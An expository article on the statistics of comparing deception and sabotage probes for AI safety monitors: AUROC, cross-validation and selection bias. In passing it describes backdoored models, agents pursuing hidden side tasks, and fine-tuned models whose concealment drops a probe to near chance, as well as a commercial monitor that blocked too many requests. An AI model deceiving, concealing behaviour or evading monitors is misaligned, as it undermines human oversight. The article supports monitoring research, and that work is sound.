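# Statistical validity of comparing probe and classifier feature sets in AI safety evaluations

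## Probes, feature sets and the scores used to compare them

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a language model's behaviour from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while turning input text into output text. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. AI safety researchers train probes to detect deception, sabotage and misuse, partly because probes add little to the cost of running the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that the monitored model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read the same conversations could double the running cost.

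Papers on probes often compare two classifiers with different inputs, called feature sets, and conclude that one feature set detects a behaviour better. The feature set that scores higher may then be used in a monitor. For example, comparisons by Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Because misaligned examples are rare and expensive to label, the choice may be based on only a few hundred conversations.

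### Building a probe

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a much-cited study of this kind in 2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Apollo's researchers collected honest and deceptive responses from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model made by Meta, in several settings. The roleplaying set, one of these collections, contains 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues in which the model speaks as a persona. The study reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 across its evaluation sets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The roleplaying set is the running example from here on.

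Building a probe requires labelled responses, and deception can be hard to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that a model playing a deceptive character may be writing fiction on request, with no intent to deceive anyone. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt that cast it as a secret service agent with something to hide, its answer included stage directions about posture and eye contact. Two probes tested on the same dialogues share the same doubtful labels, so the doubt need not favour either one. But the probe that scores higher could be better at detecting play-acting rather than deception.

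The next step is to extract activations. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B. After each layer, every token has a vector of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Researchers choose which layer and which tokens to read. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-studied design as reading a single layer at a single token. Apollo's researchers read layer 22 and used several tokens. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026). They trained it on the last five tokens of short truncated statements and scored a new response by averaging over all the tokens of the model's answer.

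Then comes the fitting, usually by logistic regression. Write x for the activation vector, w for a vector of weights of the same length and b for a constant. The probe's estimate of the probability that the response is deceptive is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Fitting finds the w and b that minimise the sum, over all training examples, of −log(probability given to the correct label), plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. This penalty, called regularisation, matters a great deal here because the roleplaying set has 287 dialogues and the vector has several thousand entries. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce the training labels perfectly, even if they are shuffled at random. Most software sets the strength of the penalty through a parameter called C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

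The vector w can also be computed without logistic regression. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic set w to the average activation of the examples with one label minus the average for the examples with the other. Trained on two one-line texts, this probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model with an implanted backdoor, though Anthropic warns that implanting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually easy to find.

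To score a new response, the researcher runs it through the language model, reads the activations at the same layer and tokens, and computes p. A monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds a chosen threshold. A pipeline is the full sequence of preprocessing, feature selection, tuning, fitting and setting the threshold. No feature set produces a score by itself, so comparing feature sets in practice always means comparing pipelines.

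### What goes into a feature set

The simplest comparison is between one layer and another. Published choices of layer vary. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI found that a layer about 75% of the way through the model worked best. Anthropic's post used the middle layer, and Apollo used layer 22, a little over a quarter of the way through its model. Readers can't tell from the layer alone how many others the researchers tried first, or which token they chose, which can matter as much as the layer.

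A second common comparison is between raw activations and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer vector with few non-zero entries. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, corresponds to a recognisable concept, so that a probe needs only a handful of them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). For each dataset, they computed every latent's average value in each of the two classes of training examples, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference between the two averages, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They then simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on validation data. That practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and, on average, did slightly worse than one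 who had no SAE probes to choose from.

Tillman and Mossing got a more favourable result for SAE probes, which beat probes on raw activations in their experiments. Part of the disagreement may come from which tokens each study used. Kantamneni and colleagues read the last token in their main experiments. Tillman and Mossing took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in the passage (max-pooling), and found that this helped SAE features and hurt raw activations. On a set of film reviews it hurt the SAE features too. The term "SAE features" therefore covers several different pipelines, and how they rank against raw activations can depend on the pooling.

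Regularisation can also bias a comparison without anybody noticing. The best C in Tillman and Mossing's sweeps was 0.1 for SAE features and 0.001 for raw activations, so using one value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by selecting the best C separately for each dataset, layer and model. This is fairer to the feature sets, but it adds many small choices, each of which requires data.

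Researchers also compare probes on activations with methods that use text, such as a classifier on simple statistics like length or word counts, or a language model that reads the transcript and scores how suspicious it is. The newest large comparison comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, who monitored AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden second one. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such scenarios, their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

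These gaps are small, and they reflect several choices about the probes and the text monitors. The strongest probes were nonlinear, and the study also introduced a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers at once. The researchers inserted a follow-up question after each of the agent's actions, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and read the activations there. They tried three wordings and used a different one on each benchmark. Their main chart leaves out commercial text monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5, which blocked too many of the requests. Tillman and Mossing acknowledge a similar weakness in their own text baseline, whose score is probably too low because they put little effort into its prompt.

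For the running example, suppose a team wants to choose between two pipelines on the roleplaying dialogues. Pipeline A fits a logistic regression to raw activations at one middle layer. Pipeline B passes the same activations through an SAE, keeps the latents that best separate the training classes, and fits a logistic regression to those. Apollo's researchers trained their probe on other material and used the roleplaying dialogues only as a test, but the team here must take both its training and test data from the same 287 dialogues.

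### AUROC and the detection rate

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a deceptive response) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (an honest response). A tie counts as half. If three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. The deceptive response scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

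The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or squeezing them all into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 without reordering them, does not change it. It also does not depend on the proportion of deceptive examples, which is useful when that proportion is an arbitrary result of how the dataset was built.

The full roleplaying set has 84 × 203 = 17,052 pairs, but they provide limited evidence because each honest dialogue appears in 203 of them. If one honest dialogue moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUROC falls by 1/84, about 0.012. The conclusions of some published comparisons depend on differences of that size.

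A deployed monitor needs a threshold for flagging responses, and AUROC does not measure how well the monitor performs at any particular threshold. Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless examples that the monitor flags, and report the detection rate, the share of deceptive examples that it catches at the same threshold. In the example with six responses, a threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three deceptive responses and flags no honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three deceptive responses but also flags one of the three honest ones.

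Real monitors need a much lower FPR than that, since nearly all traffic is harmless. Apollo used 1%. The 84 honest roleplaying dialogues are too few to set a 1% threshold, because a single false alarm among them is already an FPR of 1.2%. The Apollo recipe therefore sets the threshold on a separate set of ordinary, harmless responses and applies it to the test set.

Cooney and colleagues found that this step can change the result substantially when they tried to reproduce Apollo's work. They could match the published detection rate of 96% on the roleplaying set only by copying what appeared to be an error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the harmless responses, whereas the paper's method called for averaging the scores within each response and setting a threshold that 1% of harmless responses exceed. When they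 corrected the calibration, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so reporting it alone would not have revealed the problem.

The two measures can also diverge when the data change. On models that Cooney and colleagues had fine-tuned to conceal a behaviour, the Apollo probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, so its ranking was still somewhat informative. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses it did not flag, was 0.52, about chance level. A team should decide which measure it cares about before comparing pipelines A and B, because the order of the two could easily differ between the measures.

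### Cross-validation, uncertainty and significance tests

A probe's score on its own training dialogues is nearly worthless as evidence, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels. The team therefore has to score each pipeline on dialogues held back from training. With only 287 dialogues available, it is hard to hold back enough for testing and still leave enough for training.

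The usual compromise is k-fold cross-validation. With k = 5, the team shuffles the dialogues and splits them into five folds of 57 or 58, each with about 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues. It trains the pipeline on four folds, computes the AUROC on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The average of the five AUROCs is the pipeline's cross-validated score. Because every dialogue is used for testing, this method makes better use of scarce data than a single split, whose result can vary considerably depending on which dialogues are in the test set. Still, each fold has only about 17 honest dialogues, so one of them can shift the fold's AUROC by as much as 1/17, or about 0.06.

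The resulting number is an estimate, and another 287 dialogues from the same source would have produced a somewhat different one. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. If a probe with a fixed threshold detects a share r of n independent deceptive dialogues, the standard error of its detection rate is √(r(1 − r)/n), which is 3.1 percentage points for r = 73.2% and n = 203. Halving it would take four times as many dialogues.

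A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from roughly 67% to 79%. The 95% means that if the team repeated the whole exercise on many fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true detection rate.

AUROC has no formula quite so short, and many researchers use the bootstrap for it. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test examples, with replacement, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the score, repeat this thousands of times, and look at the spread. A bootstrap interval covers only the kind of variation that the researchers resampled. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, tested whether one probe design beats another by resampling the random seeds used to train each design. Their selected probe beat the linear baselines in every bootstrap sample.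 This is good evidence that lucky seeds do not explain the result, but it does not show how the ranking would change with a different set of prompts.

Suppose pipeline B scores 0.02 higher than pipeline A. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the two pipelines were equally good (the null hypothesis). This probability is the p-value. If p = 0.03, equally good pipelines would show a gap of 0.02 or more in 3% of such experiments. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the pipelines are equal. A large p-value does not show that they are equal either, since a small test set can hide a real difference.

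By convention, researchers report a difference when p falls below 0.05. A test's false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is how often it gives a significant result when there is no real difference. This is separate from the monitor's own false-alarm rate. If the test's assumptions hold, a cut-off of 0.05 keeps the Type I error rate at 5%, or one in twenty comparisons between equally good feature sets. If they fail, for example because the test treats related scores as independent, the true rate can be far higher, and readers can't tell this from the p-value alone.

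## What a claim that one feature set is better can mean

A significance test needs a precise definition of "equally good", but "pipeline A beats pipeline B" can mean at least three things, depending on what the researcher holds fixed. A performance gap that is strong evidence for one of these claims can be almost no evidence for another.

### Three claims

S(f, P) is the score, such as the AUROC, that a trained probe f would get on an unlimited supply of examples from a population P. In the running example, P could be all the roleplaying dialogues that the same model and scenarios might produce.

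Claim 1 is about two probes that already exist. If a and b are the trained probes, the claim is that

S(a, P) − S(b, P) > 0.

If the claim is that one trained probe is better than another, both probes' weights are fixed, so the standard error needs to include only the variation from sampling the test examples. This is the claim that matters to a company choosing between two finished monitors, and a large enough fresh test set can settle it.

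Claim 2 is about pipelines. Let D be a training set of n examples drawn from P, let r be the random seed, and write A(D, r) for the probe that pipeline A produces from them. The claim is that

E[S(A(D, r), P) − S(B(D, r), P)] > 0,

where E is the average over all training sets of size n and all seeds. The standard error must now include the training examples and the seed as well as the test examples. When Kramár and colleagues resampled the seeds of their probes, they covered r but not D. The size n is part of the claim too, since a pipeline with few inputs might win with 100 training dialogues and lose with 10,000.

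Claim 3 is that the advantage carries over to new datasets, behaviours or models. Let Q be one such setting and Δ(Q) the advantage of A over B in it. The claim is that

E[Δ(Q)] > 0,

where the average runs over all the settings that the claim is meant to cover. A team making this claim also has to say whether it retrains both pipelines in each new setting or carries the old probes over, because the winner may differ. If it tests m independent settings, the variance of the average advantage is about (τ² + v)/m. Here τ² is how much the true advantage varies from setting to setting, and v is the typical variance of the measurement within one setting. Collecting more dialogues for each dataset shrinks v and leaves τ² as it was, so precision depends mainly on the number of datasets.

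The difference between two probes can vary greatly from one setting to another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published lie-detection probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They included DolusChat, which was trained on about 130,000 responses, and a probe by Cooney and colleagues, which asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its answer. On answers that the model gave either as itself or as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, the two probes had almost the same AUROC, 0.901 for Cooney's and 0.906 for DolusChat. When the researchers placed the truthful answers under the persona's instructions as well, Cooney's probe scored 0.328 and DolusChat 0.901. On a third test, where the context made false answers more probable than true ones, Cooney's probe scored 1.000 and DolusChat 0.639.

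DolusChat's average advantage over the other probe is 0.023 across all five tests in the study's main results. If the five tests were a random sample of settings, the standard error of that average would be about 0.15. This is only a rough illustration, because the tests aren't a random sample and two of them share the same responses. Still, adding more questions to each test would do little to reduce the standard error.

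Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar pattern on ten deception datasets. The single probe that did best on a separate validation sample had an average AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they chose and scored each of these probes on the same data, which inflates the second average.

### When claims 1 and 2 disagree

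Suppose there are only five possible training sets, all equally likely, and an unlimited supply of test dialogues, so these AUROCs are exact.

| Training set | Pipeline A | Pipeline B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.91 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 | −0.07 |
| Average | 0.890 | 0.906 | −0.016 |

If a team happens to draw set 1, its probe from pipeline A is better than its probe from pipeline B, so claim 1 is true for that team. Claim 2 is still false, because A is worse than B by 0.016 on average. Perhaps the deceptive dialogues in sets 4 and 5 happen to be longer than the honest ones, and the probe on raw activations learns to detect length.

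More test dialogues would not help the team notice this. The standard deviation of A − B across the five training sets is 0.044. The standard error of a result from one training set is therefore zero for claim 1 but at least 0.044 for claim 2, more than twice the 0.02 gap the team observed. The team also cannot estimate the 0.044 from a single training set. It needs several training sets or a way to imitate them with the data it has, for which researchers usually use cross-validation.

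### What cross-validation estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary least-squares regression, a cross-validated score estimates the average error over many training sets (the quantity in claim 2) better than it estimates the error of the one model at hand (claim 1). So if a team cross-validates its pipelines on 287 dialogues, retrains the winner on all of them and deploys the result, the score may not accurately describe the deployed probe.

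The proof uses the fitted linear model's coefficients and its residuals, which are the gaps between the observed and fitted values. The model's error on new examples depends only on the coefficients, while the cross-validated estimate depends only on the residuals. This is because adding a linear function of the features to the observed values shifts every refitted model by the same function, which leaves the held-out errors unchanged. If the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent once the features are fixed, so the cross-validated estimate is independent of the fitted model's actual error. Cross-validation on a second dataset with the same features and freshly drawn outcomes would therefore estimate that model's error equally well, even though the model was not fitted to that data.

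The result also depends on a step from fixed features to random ones. Bates and colleagues let the number of examples n and the number of features grow in proportion. The variance in the model's error due to randomness in the outcomes is then of order 1/n, while the variance due to randomness in the features is only of order 1/n². The second variance becomes negligible compared with the first, and the correlation between the cross-validated estimate and the model's true error goes to zero. The same holds for the bootstrap, and for a single split if the researcher refits the model on all the data afterwards.

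None of this strictly applies to probes. The theorem assumes more examples than features, squared error and no regularisation, and a probe on the roleplaying set breaks all three assumptions. In simulations closer to the probe setting, the correlation was small for logistic regression but larger than for least squares. With regularisation, cross-validation weakly tracked the error of the particular model. A cross-validated score is therefore probably some evidence about the deployed probe, but it is mainly evidence about the pipeline. It also describes the pipeline when trained on less data, since each model in five-fold cross-validation is trained on about 230 of the 287 dialogues.

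Bates and colleagues also checked the usual confidence intervals, which treat the held-out errors as independent. One simulation resembles a small probe study and fits a regularised logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 features, four of which matter. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Each example is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. The usual formula therefore gave a variance about 2.65 times too small, and the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. In a similar simulation with 200 examples, they still missed 21% or 22% of the time, depending on which of the two errors they were meant to cover.

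To correct this, they hold out one fold, cross-validate on the rest, and measure the gap between the cross-validated estimate and the error on the held-out fold. They repeat this over many random splits, average the squared gaps, and subtract the part due to noise in the held-out fold, which gives a valid variance estimate. In the simulation with 90 examples, this lowered the miss rate to 13% or 14%, with intervals about 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones. They call the method nested cross-validation, a confusing name because it also commonly refers to a procedure for keeping tuning choices away from the test data.

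These intervals are for the error of one pipeline. A team can't assume that the same widening factor of 1.6 applies to an interval for the difference between two pipelines, because a dialogue that is hard for A is often hard for B, and part of the noise cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. The choice of test also depends on which claim the team wants to support.

### From a higher score to a better feature set

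Even if the statistics are valid and pipeline B, which uses SAE features, beats pipeline A, that alone doesn't show that SAE features are better. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain any information about deception that the vector lacks. "Better" can only mean that a simple classifier can more easily learn to extract that information from a limited number of examples. Claim 2 is therefore the natural way to state the comparison, because it fixes n.

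The larger difficulty is that pipelines with different features usually differ in other ways too. In the study by von Klinski and colleagues, all the published probes are linear and read the model's internal activations, yet their AUROCs on the first persona test ranged from 0.196 to 0.941. The researchers write that the probes differ most in their training data, and that readers should view the results mainly as a comparison of that data. One probe's training data was a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered with yes and with no, while other probes had thousands of labelled responses.

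The study also kept each original paper's rule for choosing tokens. Some probes read the final token of the answer, others skipped the last five tokens, and one read the answer to a follow-up question. For most probes, the researchers chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For two probes, this rule would have given layers 4 and 5, so the researchers used a separate roleplaying dataset to choose layers 22 and 36 instead. This was reasonable, and they disclosed that it gave the two probes an advantage, but it means they did not tune every probe the same way.

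One pair of results comes closer to isolating a cause. The researchers took a probe trained on bare true and false statements and adapted it to chat by putting the same statements in the assistant's turn and reading the token that ends the turn. With the facts and the model unchanged, the new format and token raised the probe's AUROC on the first persona test from 0.628 to 0.899. That gain of 0.27 is about ten times the gaps that often decide comparisons of feature sets.

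Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying four choices, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions again explained about 71%. These shares depend on the options the researchers tried. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions, including some that had nothing to do with deception. The results are good evidence that training instructions matter a lot, but the researchers tried only three layers on Gemma (20, 25 and 31), so the evidence that layers matter little is weak.

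Even with identical features, two probes that look equally good can behave in opposite ways. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but lie about it to a rival. Jayabahu trained two probes on ally conversations, one under a standard instruction and the other under a modified instruction. Both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally conversations under the modified instruction. On the same rival conversations, one scored an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. In ally conversations, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the training data can't determine which of the two a probe learns to read.

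In another version of the game, training on both kinds of conversation raised the AUROC on rivals from 0.006 to 1.000. But the probes trained on both kinds had about 700 examples, while the others had about 350. Jayabahu acknowledges that he did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the mixture rather than the extra data.

The cleanest design for comparing pipelines A and B changes only the features and keeps the same dialogues, folds, layer, tokens and classifier. But sharing every setting can be unfair because the two kinds of features may need different regularisation, as Tillman and Mossing found. The alternative is to tune each pipeline separately with the same number of attempts and describe the result as a comparison of tuned pipelines.

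The number of inputs is harder to equalise. If B keeps 16 latents and A uses several thousand activations, B may perform better because a classifier overfits less with 16 inputs of almost any kind. A third pipeline could test this by applying B's selection rule to the raw activations, keeping the 16 that best separate the classes, and fitting the same classifier. If it matched B, B's advantage would come from the selection step and not from the SAE.

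### Shuffled labels and random networks

Researchers also use control runs, in which they destroy something the probe is supposed to need and check whether the score falls. As Jayabahu notes, Hewitt and Liang pointed out in 2019 that a probe can be accurate without reading the property it is named for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a general test based on such controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some brain regions seemed to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

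The test runs the whole analysis on N control versions and computes

p = (1 + number of control runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (N + 1).

With 20 control runs the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the entire pipeline, including feature selection. Any score that stays reliably above chance must come from the procedure itself. If pipeline A averages an AUROC of 0.50 on shuffled labels and pipeline B averages 0.58, B's procedure is leaking information from the test labels, and its lead over A on the real labels may be an artefact.

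The shuffled-label control does not detect when near-duplicate dialogues inflate a probe's score. A probe can score well by memorising a dialogue in training and recognising a near-duplicate in the test set, but shuffling gives the two dialogues unrelated labels, so the advantage disappears from the control run. Shuffling also can't reveal that a probe detects length instead of deception, because it breaks the link between labels and length too.

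The second control keeps the real labels but replaces the language model with one that has the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons* reports this test for BERT, an older language model, on 1,000 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of the network. Much of the information was already in the words and survived the random layers. For part-of-speech labelling, probes on the trained model's middle layers did beat those on the random networks.

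A deception probe that passes the random-network control uses something the model learned in training. This matters more for claims about a model's internal states than for a monitor, which may work well by picking up on words, although a simple text classifier might then work just as well. To apply the control to a comparison, a team would run both pipelines on random networks, training a new SAE for each, and measure how much of the gap between A and B remains.

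Both controls test whether a probe beats a baseline that lacks the relevant information. Two pipelines can each pass easily even when the 0.02 gap between them is noise. A probe can also pass both controls and still measure the wrong property, if the trained model represents that property. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests for this problem. In one, the model is told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer appears in square brackets, which follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, apparently because they were tracking whether the model had followed the instruction. The exception had ranked answers mostly backwards on the first persona test, with an AUROC of 0.196, so its success here is hard to attribute to detecting truth.

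### When two ROC curves cross

All three claims depend on the score S, and changing S can change which feature set scores higher. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. If one probe's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that probe has the higher detection rate at every FPR, but the curves often cross.

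Suppose one kind of lie makes up 60% of the deceptive responses, and probe a ranks all of those above every honest response. It separates the remaining 40% from honest responses no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

Probe b detects every kind of lie, but less precisely. It puts 90% of the deceptive responses and 20% of the honest ones in a top group, puts the rest in a bottom group, and orders each group at random. Deceptive responses in the top group rank above honest ones in the bottom group, and these pairs make up 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of all deceptive-honest pairs. Pairs within the same group count half, adding 0.09 for the top group and 0.04 for the bottom one. The AUROC is 0.85, so b scores higher on this measure.

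| Measure | Probe a | Probe b |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR | 60.4% | 4.5% |
| Detection rate at 5% FPR | 62.0% | 22.5% |
| Detection rate at 20% FPR | 68.0% | 90.0% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 15%. The AUROC gives equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 100%, including many at which nobody would run a monitor. A company that monitors mostly harmless traffic and can tolerate an FPR of only 1% should choose probe a, despite its lower AUROC. Probe b would suit a first screening stage that sends 20% of honest responses and most deceptive ones to a more careful check.

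## Selection bias: choosing and scoring on the same data

The definitions in the previous section assume that a probe is scored on dialogues that had no influence on it. Researchers can easily break this assumption, because they usually need labelled data to choose the features, the layer, the regularisation strength or one probe out of many. If they score the chosen probe on the same data, its score will on average be higher than it would be on new data. This difference is called selection bias.

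Selection bias can arise in two ways. A team may screen features on the whole dataset before splitting it into folds, so the test labels influence which features are chosen. Or it may score many probes properly but report only the best score. Screening before the split can make a classifier trained on pure noise look almost perfect. Reporting only the best score often adds just a few hundredths of AUROC, but the gaps between feature sets are often no larger than that.

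### Screening features before splitting the data

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard demonstration in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They simulate 50 cases in two equal classes, each with 5,000 random features unrelated to its class, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. They select the 100 features most strongly correlated with the class labels over all 50 cases. They then use those features to cross-validate a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training case. Over 50 repetitions, the average cross-validated error is 3%.

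The mistake is screening the features on all 50 cases before cross-validation, even though the classifier itself never trains on the case it is tested on. With 50 cases, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so roughly 100 of the 5,000 features will have a correlation stronger than 0.33 by luck. These correlations were computed across all 50 cases, including those later held out, so a pattern learned from the training cases also works on the held-out ones, although it would not help predict a new case. If the analyst repeats the screening inside each fold, using only the training cases, the average error returns to about 50%.

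The same mistake is possible in Pipeline B of the running example. A team might well choose its SAE latents once, on all 287 dialogues, before splitting them into folds. The shuffled-label control would reveal the problem.

The bias is also large on real data. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) re-examined two datasets on which other groups had reported nearly error-free cancer classifiers built from two or three genes. One dataset recorded the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumours. The other recorded the activity of 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia.

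They added genes to a linear classifier one at a time, choosing each gene to give the lowest leave-one-out error (the error from cross-validation with one sample per fold). With three genes, this error was 6.5% on the colon samples and zero on the leukaemia samples. But they had used the same error to choose the genes. When they repeated the gene selection inside each fold of a ten-fold cross-validation, the error was about 15% for colon and 5% for leukaemia.

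They also checked the corrected method against data not used for selection. They split the colon samples into two halves of 31, selected genes and trained a classifier on one half, and tested it on the other. Over 50 splits, the average test error was above 15% for every number of genes they tried, and ten-fold cross-validation with the selection inside the folds gave similar estimates.

Selection bias is small when the data are easy to classify. Removing six colon samples with doubtful labels almost eliminated the estimated bias, because nearly any choice of genes could classify the remaining samples well. A probe that separates honest from deceptive dialogues almost perfectly also leaves little room for selection bias. The bias matters most on hard datasets, where researchers are also most likely to disagree about which features work.

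Screening has this effect only if it uses the labels. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) compares two kinds of screening on blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without it. Each sample had 22,277 measurements of gene activity. Keeping the 50 measurements that best separated the two groups across all 59 people gave a cross-validated AUROC of 0.998. Ranking the measurements inside each training fold instead, with the same folds and classifier, gave 0.711.

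They then ranked the measurements by how much they varied between people, ignoring the diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.502 with early screening and 0.518 with screening inside the folds. This is a weak test on its own, since the classifier learned almost nothing from those measurements either way. But a screening step that doesn't use the labels can't favour features that happen to match them. A team can therefore train an SAE on unlabelled text without causing this bias, as long as it doesn't use the test labels to choose among the latents.

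### Reporting the best of many scores

Now suppose that a team does all its screening inside the folds and computes a cross-validated AUROC for a probe at each of m layers. Write μ_j for the true AUROC at layer j and

X_j = μ_j + e_j

for the measured one, where the error e_j averages zero over repeated experiments. Each X_j is then unbiased, but the largest of them is not. For any particular layer k, the largest score is at least as large as layer k's score:

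max_j X_j ≥ X_k.

Averaging both sides over repeated experiments gives E[max_j X_j] ≥ μ_k. This holds for every layer k, including the best one, so

E[max_j X_j] ≥ max_j μ_j.

The highest measured score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best layer's true score. If the team picks a layer that isn't the best, the measured score exceeds that layer's true score by even more.

If J is the layer with the highest measured score, the selection bias is E[e_J]. The selected layer's error can't be larger than the largest error among all the layers, so the bias is at most E[max_j e_j]. The bias equals this bound when all the layers are equally good, because the layer with the highest measured score is then the one with the largest error. If one layer is far better than the rest, it is selected almost every time and the bias is close to zero.

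The ceiling has a simple formula if the errors follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair of layers. The errors are correlated because the team scores every layer on the same dialogues, and an unusually easy set of dialogues raises all the scores together. Each error can be written as the sum of a shared part and a part of its own,

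e_j = σ(√ρ · Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · Z_j),

where Z₀ and the Z_j are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The shared part moves all the layers by the same amount, so it has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. That leaves

maximum bias = c_m × σ × √(1 − ρ),

where c_m is the average value of the largest of m independent standard normal draws.

Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.8 between layers. For 32 draws, c_m is about 2.07, so the bias is 2.07 × 0.03 × √0.2, or about 0.028. The team would on average report an AUROC of 0.928 for its best layer, and would probably try to explain why deception is easiest to read there, even though all the layers are equally good.

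The next table changes one quantity at a time.

| Setting | Bias |
|---|---|
| 32 options, standard error 0.03, correlation 0.8 | 0.028 |
| Four times as many test examples (standard error 0.015) | 0.014 |
| 2 options | 0.008 |
| 1,000 options | 0.043 |
| Correlation of 0.95 | 0.014 |
| No correlation | 0.062 |

Increasing the number of options from 32 to 1,000 raises the bias by only about half, whereas removing the correlation more than doubles it. A team that tries 50 values of C gains little from luck if they all produce nearly the same probe, and can gain more by trying ten quite different methods.

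In 2009, Boulesteix and Strobl measured this bias on real data in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*. They shuffled the labels so there was nothing to learn, then ran 124 variants of ten standard classification methods on the colon dataset described above and on a dataset of 102 prostate samples. The typical error rate was 43% on the colon data and 52% on the prostate data, but the best of the 124 variants had a median error of 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data. Always guessing "tumour" on the colon data would give an error of 35%. Much of the bias came from choosing among the ten methods, and trying further settings of each method added only moderately to it.

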